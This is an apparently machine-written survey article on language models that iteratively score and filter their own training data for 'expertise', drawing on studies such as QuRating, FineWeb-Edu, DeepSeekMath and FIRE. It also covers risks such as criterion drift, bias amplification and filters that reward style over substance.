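# Language models that repeatedly filter their own training data for expertise, and how the meaning of "expertise" can drift

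## The procedure and the case for it

Iterative self-filtering is a proposed way of building language models in which each model helps choose the training data for the next. Developers train a model on a large collection of documents, use it to rate every document for expertise, and train a successor on the highest-rated ones. The successor then becomes the rater. In a related version, the model also writes new text, and the developers keep the best of it. Supporters hope that the data and the models will improve together. The main worry is that the standard may change, because in practice "expertise" means whatever the current model rates highly, and each cycle replaces that model.

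Companies already use parts of this procedure, and researchers have studied other parts mathematically or in small experiments. No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a language model's training corpus with expertise as the criterion, so the evidence comes from cases that resemble it to varying degrees.

### Training and scoring

A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets gradually better at predicting the next token. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words (quoted on Simon Willison's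 Weblog). Meta (2024) pretrained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training is a broader term that covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and the training software rewards the better ones.

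In model-based scoring, developers give a model, called the scorer, a document and an instruction such as "rate from 0 to 5 how much expertise this text shows" and record the number. Running a large model over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute, so developers often have it rate a sample, then train a small model, called a distilled scorer, to imitate those ratings and use it on the rest. Meta similarly used one generation of models to help build the next when it had Llama 2 generate the training data for Llama 3's text-quality classifiers.

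### The loop and its three designs

The full set of documents from which developers choose is the pool. The basic loop runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the pool.
2. Score every document with that model, or with a distilled scorer that copies it.
3. Keep the documents above a threshold, which may be a fixed score or a fixed share such as the top tenth.
4. Train a successor on the documents that remain.
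5. Make the successor the scorer and return to step 2.

One cycle of scoring, selecting and training is a round. What goes back to the scorer in the next round depends on the design.

In nested filtering, each round scores only the documents that the previous round kept. A document that the first scorer rejects never comes back, even if a later, better scorer would have rated it highly. Robin Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* formalizes this version of the loop for removing harmful content.

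Full re-scoring gives such documents another chance, because every new model scores the original pool again. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) applies this to CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The researchers filtered the entire dataset with each trained model, then trained the next from scratch on the new selection for the same number of steps. The second model performed better than the first.

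The remaining design is generate and select, in which the model writes new documents and the scorer picks among them. This makes the process a self-consuming loop, which repeatedly trains a generative model on data that include its own earlier output. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between "static curation" of a fixed stock of existing text and "synthetic generation" from the model itself.

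The choice between nested filtering and full re-scoring greatly affects how much data remains. If the pool has *N* tokens and each round keeps a share *p*, nested filtering leaves *N* × *p*^*k* tokens after *k* rounds, while full re-scoring always leaves *N* × *p*. For example, if the pool has 10 trillion tokens and each round keeps the top tenth, nested filtering leaves 1 trillion tokens after one round, 100 billion after two and 10 billion after three. Full re-scoring leaves 1 trillion each time, but it requires scoring all 10 trillion in every round.

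Ten billion tokens is very little training data. Meta estimated that an 8-billion-parameter model makes the best use of its computing budget when trained on about 200 billion tokens, and Meta's own models kept improving far beyond that. Developers could train on the same 10 billion tokens several times, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after around four passes. Real filters can also keep much less than a tenth of the data. DCLM-Baseline, a research corpus drawn from the web archive Common Crawl, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion. Filtering the result again at the same rate would leave about 60 billion.

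If developers discard only documents below a fixed score, such as 3 out of 5, nested filtering stops shrinking the pool once every remaining document passes. If they instead keep a fixed share, such as the top tenth, the pool shrinks by the same proportion in every round, however good the text has become.

### Four meanings of "expertise"

All three designs need a criterion, and "expertise" could stand for at least four:

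- difficulty: the text takes expertise to understand;
- authorship: an expert wrote it;
- correctness: its claims are true;
- usefulness: training on it makes the next model more capable.

Andrew Wiles's 1993 manuscript on Fermat's Last Theorem counts as expert by difficulty and by authorship, because few mathematicians could follow it and its author was a leading number theorist. It fails on correctness, because the proof had a gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. Its usefulness depends on the model being trained, since a strong model might learn a good deal of sound mathematics from it and a weak one might learn only the notation. A scorer that favors dense specialist prose would keep the manuscript, but one that could check proofs would reject it.

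Text can be useful for training without being expert on any of the other three readings. Mohri and colleagues took extra web documents, shuffled the words in each, and added the result to a pool of about 670 million tokens. One of their samples is recognisably a forum page about toy quadcopters. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with the scrambled text mixed in. A model with 330 million parameters, after enough training, did better than on the clean pool alone in every mixture except the one with eight times as much scrambled text as pool. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can still learn from which words occur together.

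The experiment also shows that a document's usefulness depends on the model. A page can be useless to one generation and valuable to the next, or the reverse. If "expertise" means usefulness, the designers should want some change in the selected documents from round to round. Under the other readings, that change needs an explanation, because training a new model does not alter a page's correctness or its author.

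The intended meaning of "expertise" is what the designers want the word to pick out. The working definition is what the scorer's ratings pick out in practice, and the proxy gap is the difference between the two at a given moment. A scorer that rates jargon as expertise has a proxy gap from the start, and that gap could stay the same for ten rounds. Drift is a change in the working definition from one round to the next.

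### The argument for repeating the process

Karpathy's 2024 remarks are the best-known statement of the hope. He argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need the large ones to rework the training data into a better form. He described "a staircase of improvement", with each model helping to prepare the data for the next, until a "perfect training set" is left. He thought that even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on such a set, though it might do slightly worse on a knowledge test because it would not remember all of its chemistry.

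That last concession shows that Karpathy wants text that teaches reasoning and is content to lose much of the text that only teaches facts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he described a random document from a frontier laboratory's pretraining set as "total garbage", full of stock tickers and slop, and said that intelligent models should narrow the set to its "cognitive components". An accurate table of boiling points compiled by a chemist would meet a test of authorship and correctness but might still have no place in his perfect set.

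A forum comment from about the same period proposed something closer to the loop itself. It appeared under Roger Dearnaley's *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023), a post about pretraining models on text labeled for good and bad content. The commenter suggested building a "clean" model, able to produce only text that its makers find desirable or smart, and then using it to re-evaluate all the text on the internet, which is full re-scoring with two rounds. The commenter compared this to industry, which had to use crude and dirty methods before it could develop clean ones. Another participant preferred to have people supply the labels, through something like an extended Wikipedia with reputation-weighted voting, with models producing only a first draft for humans to verify.

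*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why a model should be able to improve on the data that produced it. A finished model has absorbed information from its entire training set, and developers can apply all of it to one example at a time. For instance, a weak page on kidney disease was one page among billions in training, but when the model later scores that page, it draws on everything else it has learned about kidneys.

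The paper's own method combines selection with rewriting. It splits documents into short chunks, and a strong existing model, the teacher, writes an improved version of each. A judge model then compares the original, the rewrite and the student model's own attempts, and the student learns from the version the judge prefers. Compared with standard pretraining, this raised factuality by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% in relative terms. However, the student had 1.4 billion parameters, while the teachers and judges were a Llama model with 8 billion and an OpenAI model with 120 billion. The result is good evidence that a stronger model can improve a weaker one's training, but it doesn't show whether a model can do the same for a successor of its own size, round after round, as the loop requires.

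Developers do pass data from one generation of models to the next. According to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a speaker from OpenAI said at the August 2025 launch that the company had used its earlier model o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5. He said this foreshadowed a "recursive self-improvement loop", but did not explain how OpenAI selected the material.

### Limits and dangers

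The oldest objection is that the quality of the filter limits how much such a loop can improve a model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2022) imagined a model that writes short stories, trains on the best of them and repeats. Once the filter can no longer tell a very good story from an extremely good one, harsimony argued, selection no longer favors better stories and the model stops improving.

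The writer gwern replied that this was "a narrow way to look at it" and that the better question is where new information comes from. A program that learns Go by playing itself needs no clever filter, because the rules determine who won, and it can generate new positions for as long as it has computing power. A model practising French has no such source of new information. OpenAI had improved a small GPT-3 model's French by training it on translations from a large one, although those translations contained very little information about the language. On gwern's account, the small model already had most of the ability and lacked only a clear signal of which task to perform. Supplying that signal is "a trick that only works once", and further practice will not reveal the gender of a French noun the model has never seen.

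Filtering human documents is less closed than the circle gwern had in mind, because the pool may hold facts that the model failed to learn the first time, and a successor that sees those pages in a higher concentration may learn them. But the ratings only change the proportions of what is already in the pool, and under nested filtering each round also leaves less text to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) puts the limit at a "human-quality ceiling": filtering removes text far below the level of the best human work, but going above that level requires constructing new data. Laboratories already pay specialists to write new material close to the ceiling. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations.

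Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering helps at all. They compared training on a pool of 670 million tokens with training on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more parameters, given enough training steps, did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that using no filter may become the best choice once training uses around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By their rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that is about 160,000 times the roughly 6 × 10^24 operations used to train Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. At budgets like Llama 3's, filtering still helps, so the loop can still be justified as a way to save computation.

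None of these objections depends on the criterion changing, but that risk is central to "supervising AIs improving AIs", a research agenda that Quintin Pope set out in 2023, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. They considered improvement through data riskier than improvement through better algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data and because models were already good at simple curation tasks. In one of their scenarios, which is close to self-filtering, a model with a slight bias against some group removes texts that it rates as factually implausible from its own pretraining data. It discards a few too many favourable texts about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model, trained on the filtered data, starts with a stronger bias and filters accordingly.

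Pope generalises this scenario to positive feedback loops, in which any mild preference or belief can grow from one round to the next. He lists semantic drift, in which a model's words stop meaning what they used to, as a separate danger. He suggests that several rounds of training on self-curated data could cause it, as models lose contact with the human text that first gave their words meaning, small errors compound, and training narrows to particular tasks. He proposes tying concepts to stable external references. Such a reference is an anchor, which the loop cannot alter. Examples include fresh expert labels, exact answers and untouched human data.

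These were hypotheses, and Pope offered no experiment on repeated filtering to support them. The agenda proposed measuring change without deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers would sample text from a model before and after retraining, sort the samples into clusters by content, and check whether either version dominates a cluster. If 90% of the "positive statements about geese" come from the retrained model, the training has probably made the model more positive about geese. A filtering loop allows a more direct check. Young recommends listing the documents that one model accepted and the next rejected, and reading them.

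## Filters already used to find expert text

Developers of language models now routinely use one model to rate another's training text. Some of these filters look for expertise or something close to it, and a few pipelines repeat the rating over several rounds. Unlike the proposed loop, most score the pool only once and use a scorer that is not an earlier version of the model in training. Developers' reports show that model-based filtering is practical on a web-sized pool. No developer has published a comparison of one round with several in which each newly trained model becomes the scorer, so the reports don't show what repetition adds.

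### Pairwise ratings of required expertise

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested "required expertise" as a criterion for pretraining data. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, pairs of excerpts of up to 512 tokens and asked which text "requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it". The question is only about how difficult a text is, not who wrote it or whether it is correct.

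They had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts because it was more reliable at that than at grading texts one by one. In a small trial, they ranked ten documents by writing style themselves. The model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, and its marks out of ten had a correlation of 0.61. GPT-3.5 also tended to pick a text because of its position in the prompt, so they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged over repeated answers.

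After collecting judgments on 250,000 pairs, they converted them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If document A has rating *a* and document B has rating *b*, the probability that the judge picks B is

*P*(B over A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*a* − *b*))

B has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two texts have equal ratings, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to assign the ratings that best reproduced GPT-3.5's choices, then rated a pool of 260 billion tokens. On new pairs where GPT-3.5's choices clearly favored one text, the smaller model's ratings favored the same text 95% of the time.

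Only the differences between ratings matter in this formula, so a rating of 2 means nothing by itself. A new scorer trained on new pairs could have a different zero point. Developers who repeated the procedure therefore couldn't reuse a cut-off from an earlier round, whereas they could try to reuse one like "3 out of 5".

Wettig and colleagues used easy cases to check whether GPT-3.5 could identify texts that need expertise. They paired texts that plainly do, such as technical papers, advanced textbooks and patents, with texts that plainly do not, such as nursery rhymes and WikiHow articles. GPT-3.5's choices matched theirs on 98.5% of the pairs. The test did not include the harder task of telling a sound specialist article from a confused one.

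They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from the pool. Some runs used only the highest-rated or lowest-rated documents. Others drew documents at random but favored those with high (or low) ratings. In the runs that favored high ratings, a document one standard deviation above the average was about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one, so easy text became rarer without disappearing. Two more runs used randomly chosen documents sorted by expertise.

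| Training data (30 billion tokens) | Perplexity | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Highest-rated for expertise only | 11.54 | 43.9 |
| Lowest-rated for expertise only | 11.28 | 42.3 |
| Weighted towards high ratings | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Weighted towards low ratings | 8.95 | 45.0 |
| Random selection, easiest text first | 8.92 | 45.5 |
| Random selection, hardest text first | 8.96 | 45.4 |

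The model trained only on the text with the highest expertise ratings had the worst perplexity in the table, meaning it was the worst at predicting text it had not seen. It scored higher than the model trained on randomly selected text on reading comprehension (52.8 against 50.9), but lower on PIQA, a test of how to do ordinary physical tasks (57.8 against 68.6).

Training on the lowest-rated text raised perplexity almost as much, which suggests that the main problem was narrow coverage rather than difficulty. A mild preference for difficult text raised task scores by about one point, while a mild preference for easy text made almost no difference. The top-rated run kept a little over a tenth of the pool, so one round of strict filtering was enough to cause this damage.

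Sorting the random selection from easiest to hardest helped slightly on both measures. The reverse order helped the task scores nearly as much, so there is little reason to think that finishing on expert text caused the gain. Educational value was the most useful of the four criteria that Wettig and colleagues tried, which included expertise. A model trained on text selected with weights based on that rating scored 46.7 on the tasks, about the same as a model trained on 50% more random text.

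The researchers also applied the expertise rating to a collection of web pages in which people describe themselves, using weighted sampling to keep a tenth of the pages. This kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows but only 6% of those by crafters and quilters. An experienced quilter is an expert in the ordinary sense, but readers rarely need much prior knowledge to understand a page about quilting. If the designers intend "expertise" to mean that the author is an expert, this mismatch is a proxy gap.

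### Scales for professionalism and educational value

Other developers ask for a grade instead of a comparison. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, refined the required-expertise criterion into a five-point scale for "professionalism", which their prompt defines as "the degree of expertise and prerequisite knowledge required to comprehend" a text. The rater adds points as the text meets successive descriptions:

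- 1 point: nursery rhymes, children's books and other basic material;
- 2 points: popular science and novels;
- 3 points: detailed articles and introductions to complex topics;
- 4 points: academic papers and advanced textbooks;
- 5 points: advanced papers, complex technical manuals and patents.

The rater's prompt also includes an instruction to consider accuracy, but each additional point depends mainly on how much background the reader needs, so Wiles's flawed 1993 manuscript on Fermat's Last Theorem would presumably get all five points.

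Zhuang and colleagues chose their rater by comparing seven models with GPT-4 on 1,000 documents. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4 most closely, so they used it to label a large sample (500,000 documents according to the main text, a million according to the appendix). They then trained a 149-million-parameter scorer on those labels. GPT-4's ratings are therefore the standard for the whole process. If GPT-4 rates jargon as expertise, choosing the model that agrees with it most will not correct the error.

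A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens selected for professionalism averaged 45.26 on eight tasks, compared with 43.78 for random selection. Selecting for readability (45.89) or cleanliness (45.68) worked better. The older required-expertise rating also beat random selection, with 45.29, although taking the top-rated documents had lowered the average in *QuRating*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, since the eight tasks leave out PIQA, where the *QuRating* model's score dropped the most.

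The main purpose of *Meta-rater* was to combine 25 scores. Zhuang and colleagues trained 256 tiny models, each on data selected using random weights for the scores, and recorded how well each model predicted held-out text. They used the results to estimate the best weights. The resulting combination reached 47.01. By weight, professionalism ranked 18th and required expertise 21st, while the proportion of words containing no letters tied for second. The ranking exaggerates the differences, because equal weights would be 4% each and professionalism received 4.05%. Expertise contributed a roughly average amount to the mix.

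In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used a model to help choose the criteria. They showed GPT-4 documents with unusually high or low perplexity, asked it to explain what made them unusual, and developed 13 criteria from its answers, including professionalism. GPT-4 then graded 35,700 documents, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reproduce the grades. Compared with random selection, selecting the most professional text raised the average score on the same ten tasks as *QuRating* from 44.9 to 46.9, but worsened perplexity from 10.70 to 11.27. Its task average was the lowest of the 13 criteria.

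The gain over random selection that Peng and colleagues report is uncertain. Their task scores for random selection are identical to those in *QuRating*, although the two teams drew on different pools. Peng and colleagues most likely reused the *QuRating* scores instead of training a new baseline. If so, the comparison reflects the difference between the pools as well as the effect of the filter.

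Educational value, which performed best in *QuRating*, is also the criterion behind FineWeb-Edu, an openly released corpus. Its developers started from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. In a test with a 1.71-billion-parameter model, the filtered text raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

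This filter is designed to avoid the most expert text. Its developers noticed that the model might give higher scores to highly technical pages, such as research abstracts, so they instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. A page can lose points for being too advanced. The developers compared several cut-offs and chose 3 because it gave the best balance between results on academic tests and on tests of everyday reasoning.

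The recipe is still in use. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu classifier because they considered restrictions on the original incompatible with their development policy. They replaced Llama 3 with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. This shows that a scorer can change for legal or practical reasons while the criterion keeps its name, although it isn't a round of the loop, because Qwen3 isn't descended from Llama 3. Even with the same instructions, two models may give a 3 to different pages.

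### Models that prepare data for other models

Meta came closer to having a model repeatedly filter its own training data when it used Llama 2 to label the training data for Llama 3's quality classifiers, because the labeler belonged to the same family as the model being trained. But this was only one step, from Llama 2 to Llama 3. To find out whether the standard had changed, Meta would have to give Llama 3 the same instructions and pages and compare its labels with Llama 2's.

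*Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of programming models, describes filtering code using grades from another company's model, although its subtitle is "Let the Code Model Curate Data for Itself". ByteDance had DeepSeek-V2-Chat grade 222,066 code files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these grades to score the rest, and discarded roughly the lowest tenth, leaving about a trillion tokens of code. Deleting duplicates and files with syntax errors had already removed about 98% of the raw data, so the scoring accounts for a small part of the total filtering.

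Most of these four qualities concern presentation, although the definition of reusability requires code to be free of logical errors. In ByteDance's own example, a neatly commented Python function should print "Freezing" for temperatures below zero, but it tests whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. The developers use the example to argue that human rules of thumb are unreliable, but a model that rewards tidy code could misjudge this function too.

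They did find a similar bias when they scored web pages about code. Shopping sites and documentation scored high because of their regular formatting, while forums scored low despite their valuable content. The developers noticed this by comparing scores across types of website, and set out to correct it. An automated loop would need a similar check, or the bias against forums could grow with each round, as in Pope's scenario.

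Some newer pipelines have models rewrite documents instead of just rating them. This tests an assumption behind the loop, that a more capable model will produce better data for its successor. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found no support for this assumption when it compared rewriters by size. In its experiments, versions of Google's Gemma 3 rewrote web text, and small models were trained on the output. Models trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter version scored 15.31 on average, and those trained on text from the 27-billion version scored 14.76. For trained models with 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, the rewriter needed at least 1 billion parameters, but going to 12 or 27 billion brought no gain that justified the extra compute. This contradicts earlier work on rewriting, and it may not apply to scoring, where a larger model might still be better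 at catching errors.

In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), a model works out what is wrong with the data by reading samples of text and recording each quality problem it finds in a shared database. Before adding a problem, it reads the existing entries so that it can build on them. Its instructions define good text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe, but do not list expertise as a criterion. People can read the accumulated list of problems and see how it has grown, which is an advantage over a scorer whose standard is hidden in its parameters.

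Models can also influence which documents enter the pool. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, a web crawler that uses a model's estimate of a page's training value to decide which links to visit first. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. In a loop, however, such a crawler would limit full re-scoring, because later scorers couldn't evaluate pages it hadn't downloaded.

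### Repeated rounds

The best-documented repetition comes from mathematics, and its main purpose was to find more text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wanted to collect mathematical pages from Common Crawl, which left them with 40 billion pages after they removed duplicates. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a classifier to tell 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection, OpenWebMath, from 500,000 random web pages.
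2. They ranked the pages in the pool by the classifier's score and kept the best. In the first round this was 40 billion tokens.
3. They looked for websites where the classifier had collected more than 10% of the pages, and people marked which addresses on those sites contained mathematics.
4. They added the pages that the classifier had missed at those addresses to its training examples, retrained it and searched again.

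After four rounds, the dataset contained 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens, three times as much as after the first. Collection stopped because nearly 98% of the fourth round's data had already been found in the third.

Every round searched the whole pool, so this is a form of full re-scoring. But the scorer was fastText, a simple program that classifies documents by their words and short phrases, and the language model Shao and colleagues were building was not used in the selection. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) explains that such simple tools are used because mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so a classifier has to process every document to find it, and only very efficient methods can do that.

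The human labels in step 3 tie the classifier to human judgments of what counts as mathematics. They also allowed the collection to grow, because the first classifier was trained on too narrow a set of examples and people added the kinds of page it had missed. The stopping rule measures only whether successive rounds agree, so a classifier that consistently misidentified mathematics would pass just as easily. The filter also selects for topic rather than level of expertise, so a page of school exercises can count as much as a research discussion.

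A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 23.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on the finished corpus, compared with 11.5% after training on OpenWebMath and 14.3% after training on the larger Proof-Pile-2. But these tests do not compare the finished corpus with its own first round, so the gain could come from its size, its Chinese pages or the human labels as well as from the repetition. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) nevertheless describes iterative training as a proven way to improve classifiers for mathematics and code, citing *DeepSeekMath* and a similar project for code.

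*OpenCoder* (2024), a similar project, began with 500,000 code-related pages and collected about 220 gigabytes of text in three rounds. Its developers also had to intervene, because the classifier failed to recognize question pages from Stack Overflow, a large forum for programmers. They identified those pages by web address and added them to the examples.

Such errors can be hard to spot from a classifier's own test results. *MegaMath* (2025) retrained its mathematics classifier for a second round, using relevance grades from a Llama 3.1 model. The classifier easily scored above 90% on test pages similar to its training examples, but the researchers found that these scores masked its true performance, so they built another test from research papers, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and textbooks. A loop that tests each scorer on documents chosen by the previous one would have the same problem,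 and it would get worse if each round made the documents more alike.

In *FIRE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of repeated filtering on a language-model corpus. They combined the four *QuRating* scores, including required expertise, into one rating, giving less weight to scores that largely duplicate the others. In the one-step version, they ranked a pool of 627 billion tokens and kept the top 20 billion. In the progressive version, they discarded the lowest-rated 40%, recalculated the weights from the remaining documents, and repeated this until they were close to 20 billion tokens, which takes about six passes.

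A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 50.4 on eight tasks after progressive selection, 50.0 after one-step selection and 47.5 after random selection. Most of the benefit came from the combined rating, and repetition added 0.4 points. That gain was uneven, as the PIQA score rose by 2.7 points while scores on two other tasks fell by more than a point each. Repetition changed how much each score counted, but the four scorers stayed the same. No model trained on the selected text became a scorer, so the experiment leaves out the step that could make the meaning of "expertise" drift.

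## What quality scores measure

A self-filtering loop starts by selecting whatever its first scorer rewards, so any gap between that and expertise affects the selection from the first round. Researchers have audited several filters that developers apply only once, and found that scores depend partly on format and style. They also found that a filter can raise a model's test results without selecting the kind of text its designers intended. Most of these audits examined filters for "quality" or "educational value" rather than expertise, but a filter for expertise would use the same methods.

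### Filters built on a trusted set

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is trained to predict grades given by a large model. Another common design, used in the first round of the *DeepSeekMath* search, needs no grades. Developers train a classifier to distinguish a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia articles or solved questions, from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages it scores as most likely to come from the trusted set. DCLM-Baseline comes from this kind of filter.

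Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, worked out what such a score measures. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability of document *x* under the trusted set and *W*(*x*) its probability under the web. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of examples of each, Bayes' rule gives the score that an ideal classifier would assign:

*s*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) / (*T*(*x*) + *W*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) / *W*(*x*)

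The score rises with the ratio *r*, so a document can score high because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare on the web. Suppose a plain explanatory article has a probability of 10 in a billion under both the trusted set and the web. An exercise in an unusual format has a probability of 1 in a billion under the trusted set and 0.01 in a billion under the web. The article is ten times as likely as the exercise under the trusted set, but its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.50, while the exercise has a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99.

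By the same formula, if developers keep only pages with a ratio of at least *τ*, each remaining page appears in proportion to *W*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) / *r*(*x*). The selection is a distorted version of the trusted set, because it lacks documents with a ratio below *τ* and, among the rest, gives less weight to those with the highest ratios. A stricter filter has a higher *τ*, so more of the trusted documents would fail it.

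A filter might not select for expert text even if experts wrote its entire trusted set. For example, a physician might answer questions on a forum in everyday language. Her answers could rank below a page laid out like a journal abstract because they look much like the rest of the web, even if the trusted set contained many similar answers.

The derivation assumes an ideal classifier, which real classifiers only approximate. It also doesn't cover filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which have no trusted set and no built-in preference for text that is rare on the web.

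### Better test results from text unlike the trusted set

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using five trusted sets, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered data. One trusted set, ARC-Easy (the easier ARC science questions), was also the main test. The others were OpenOrca (worked answers generated by GPT models), KnowledgePile, OpenWebMath, and a mixture of assistant-style answers and Reddit explanations.

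Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, although with OpenWebMath the strictest setting lowered it. If the filters worked by finding text like the trusted set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set. This happened only when ARC-Easy was the trusted set. With the other four, mild filtering helped and strict filtering hurt. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

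To find out why, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten bands by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top band and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The classifier was in effect filtering the trusted set as well as the web, and the part it favored was also the most similar to ARC-Easy.

Another method sorts web text into clusters by topic and samples from them to match the trusted set. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, its models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did but scored lower on the test. They did better on both measures only when the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself.

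Classifiers can also learn accidental features. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier learned to score short texts higher. Training it on different OpenOrca texts did not remove this bias. The bias disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier with web examples of similar length.

The researchers tested repeated filtering once. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus, trained a second classifier with that selection as the new trusted set, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first. The second selection was also far stricter, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repeating the filter from that of keeping less text.

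### A test for a scale of quality

Nait Saada and colleagues then asked whether the scores behave like a scale of quality at all. They proposed a test that they call data-conditioning. Normally, the best preparation for predicting one kind of text is to train on that kind. But if some text is so disordered that a model learns little from it, training on cleaner text may work better even for predicting the disordered text. One dataset is better conditioned than another if

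loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

where a lower loss means better prediction.

The researchers first tried this on a scale they controlled, by putting the tokens of some documents in random order. A model trained on a collection with fewer shuffled documents generally did better on a more heavily shuffled collection than a model trained on that collection. The exception was training on text with no shuffling. The ordering changed little between models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

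They found no such ordering when they repeated the test with bands of web text ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. Training on text with average scores worked better than training on the bottom 30% for predicting text in the bottom 30%, as one would expect if the scores measured quality. But it also worked better than training on the top 5% for predicting text in the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

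This result is evidence against treating the score as a general measure of how clean or instructive a text is. The top-rated text may still be good. An advanced chemistry paper could be excellent and still do little to help a model predict shopping pages, so a good filter for expertise might fail the test too. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this kind of filtering only as a way to bring training data closer to the tests.

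### Restyling pages to look like Wikipedia

Filters that copy a large model's grades also have a problem with style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

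| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Low-scoring pages newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

The paper's abstract puts the share of reversed FineWeb-Edu filtering decisions slightly higher, at about 7%. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb. If every page adopted this style, the filter might accept over 50% more text, though this estimate is rough because the 9% is a share of tokens and the reversals are measured in pages.

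One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original began "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had" and scored 0.52. The rewritten version had a heading about the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", called the customer "a user", and scored 2.76. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. But a lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, barely changed.

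Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and restyling raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all of them. In books and literature, a restyled page at the 25th percentile scored nearly as high as the median original page.

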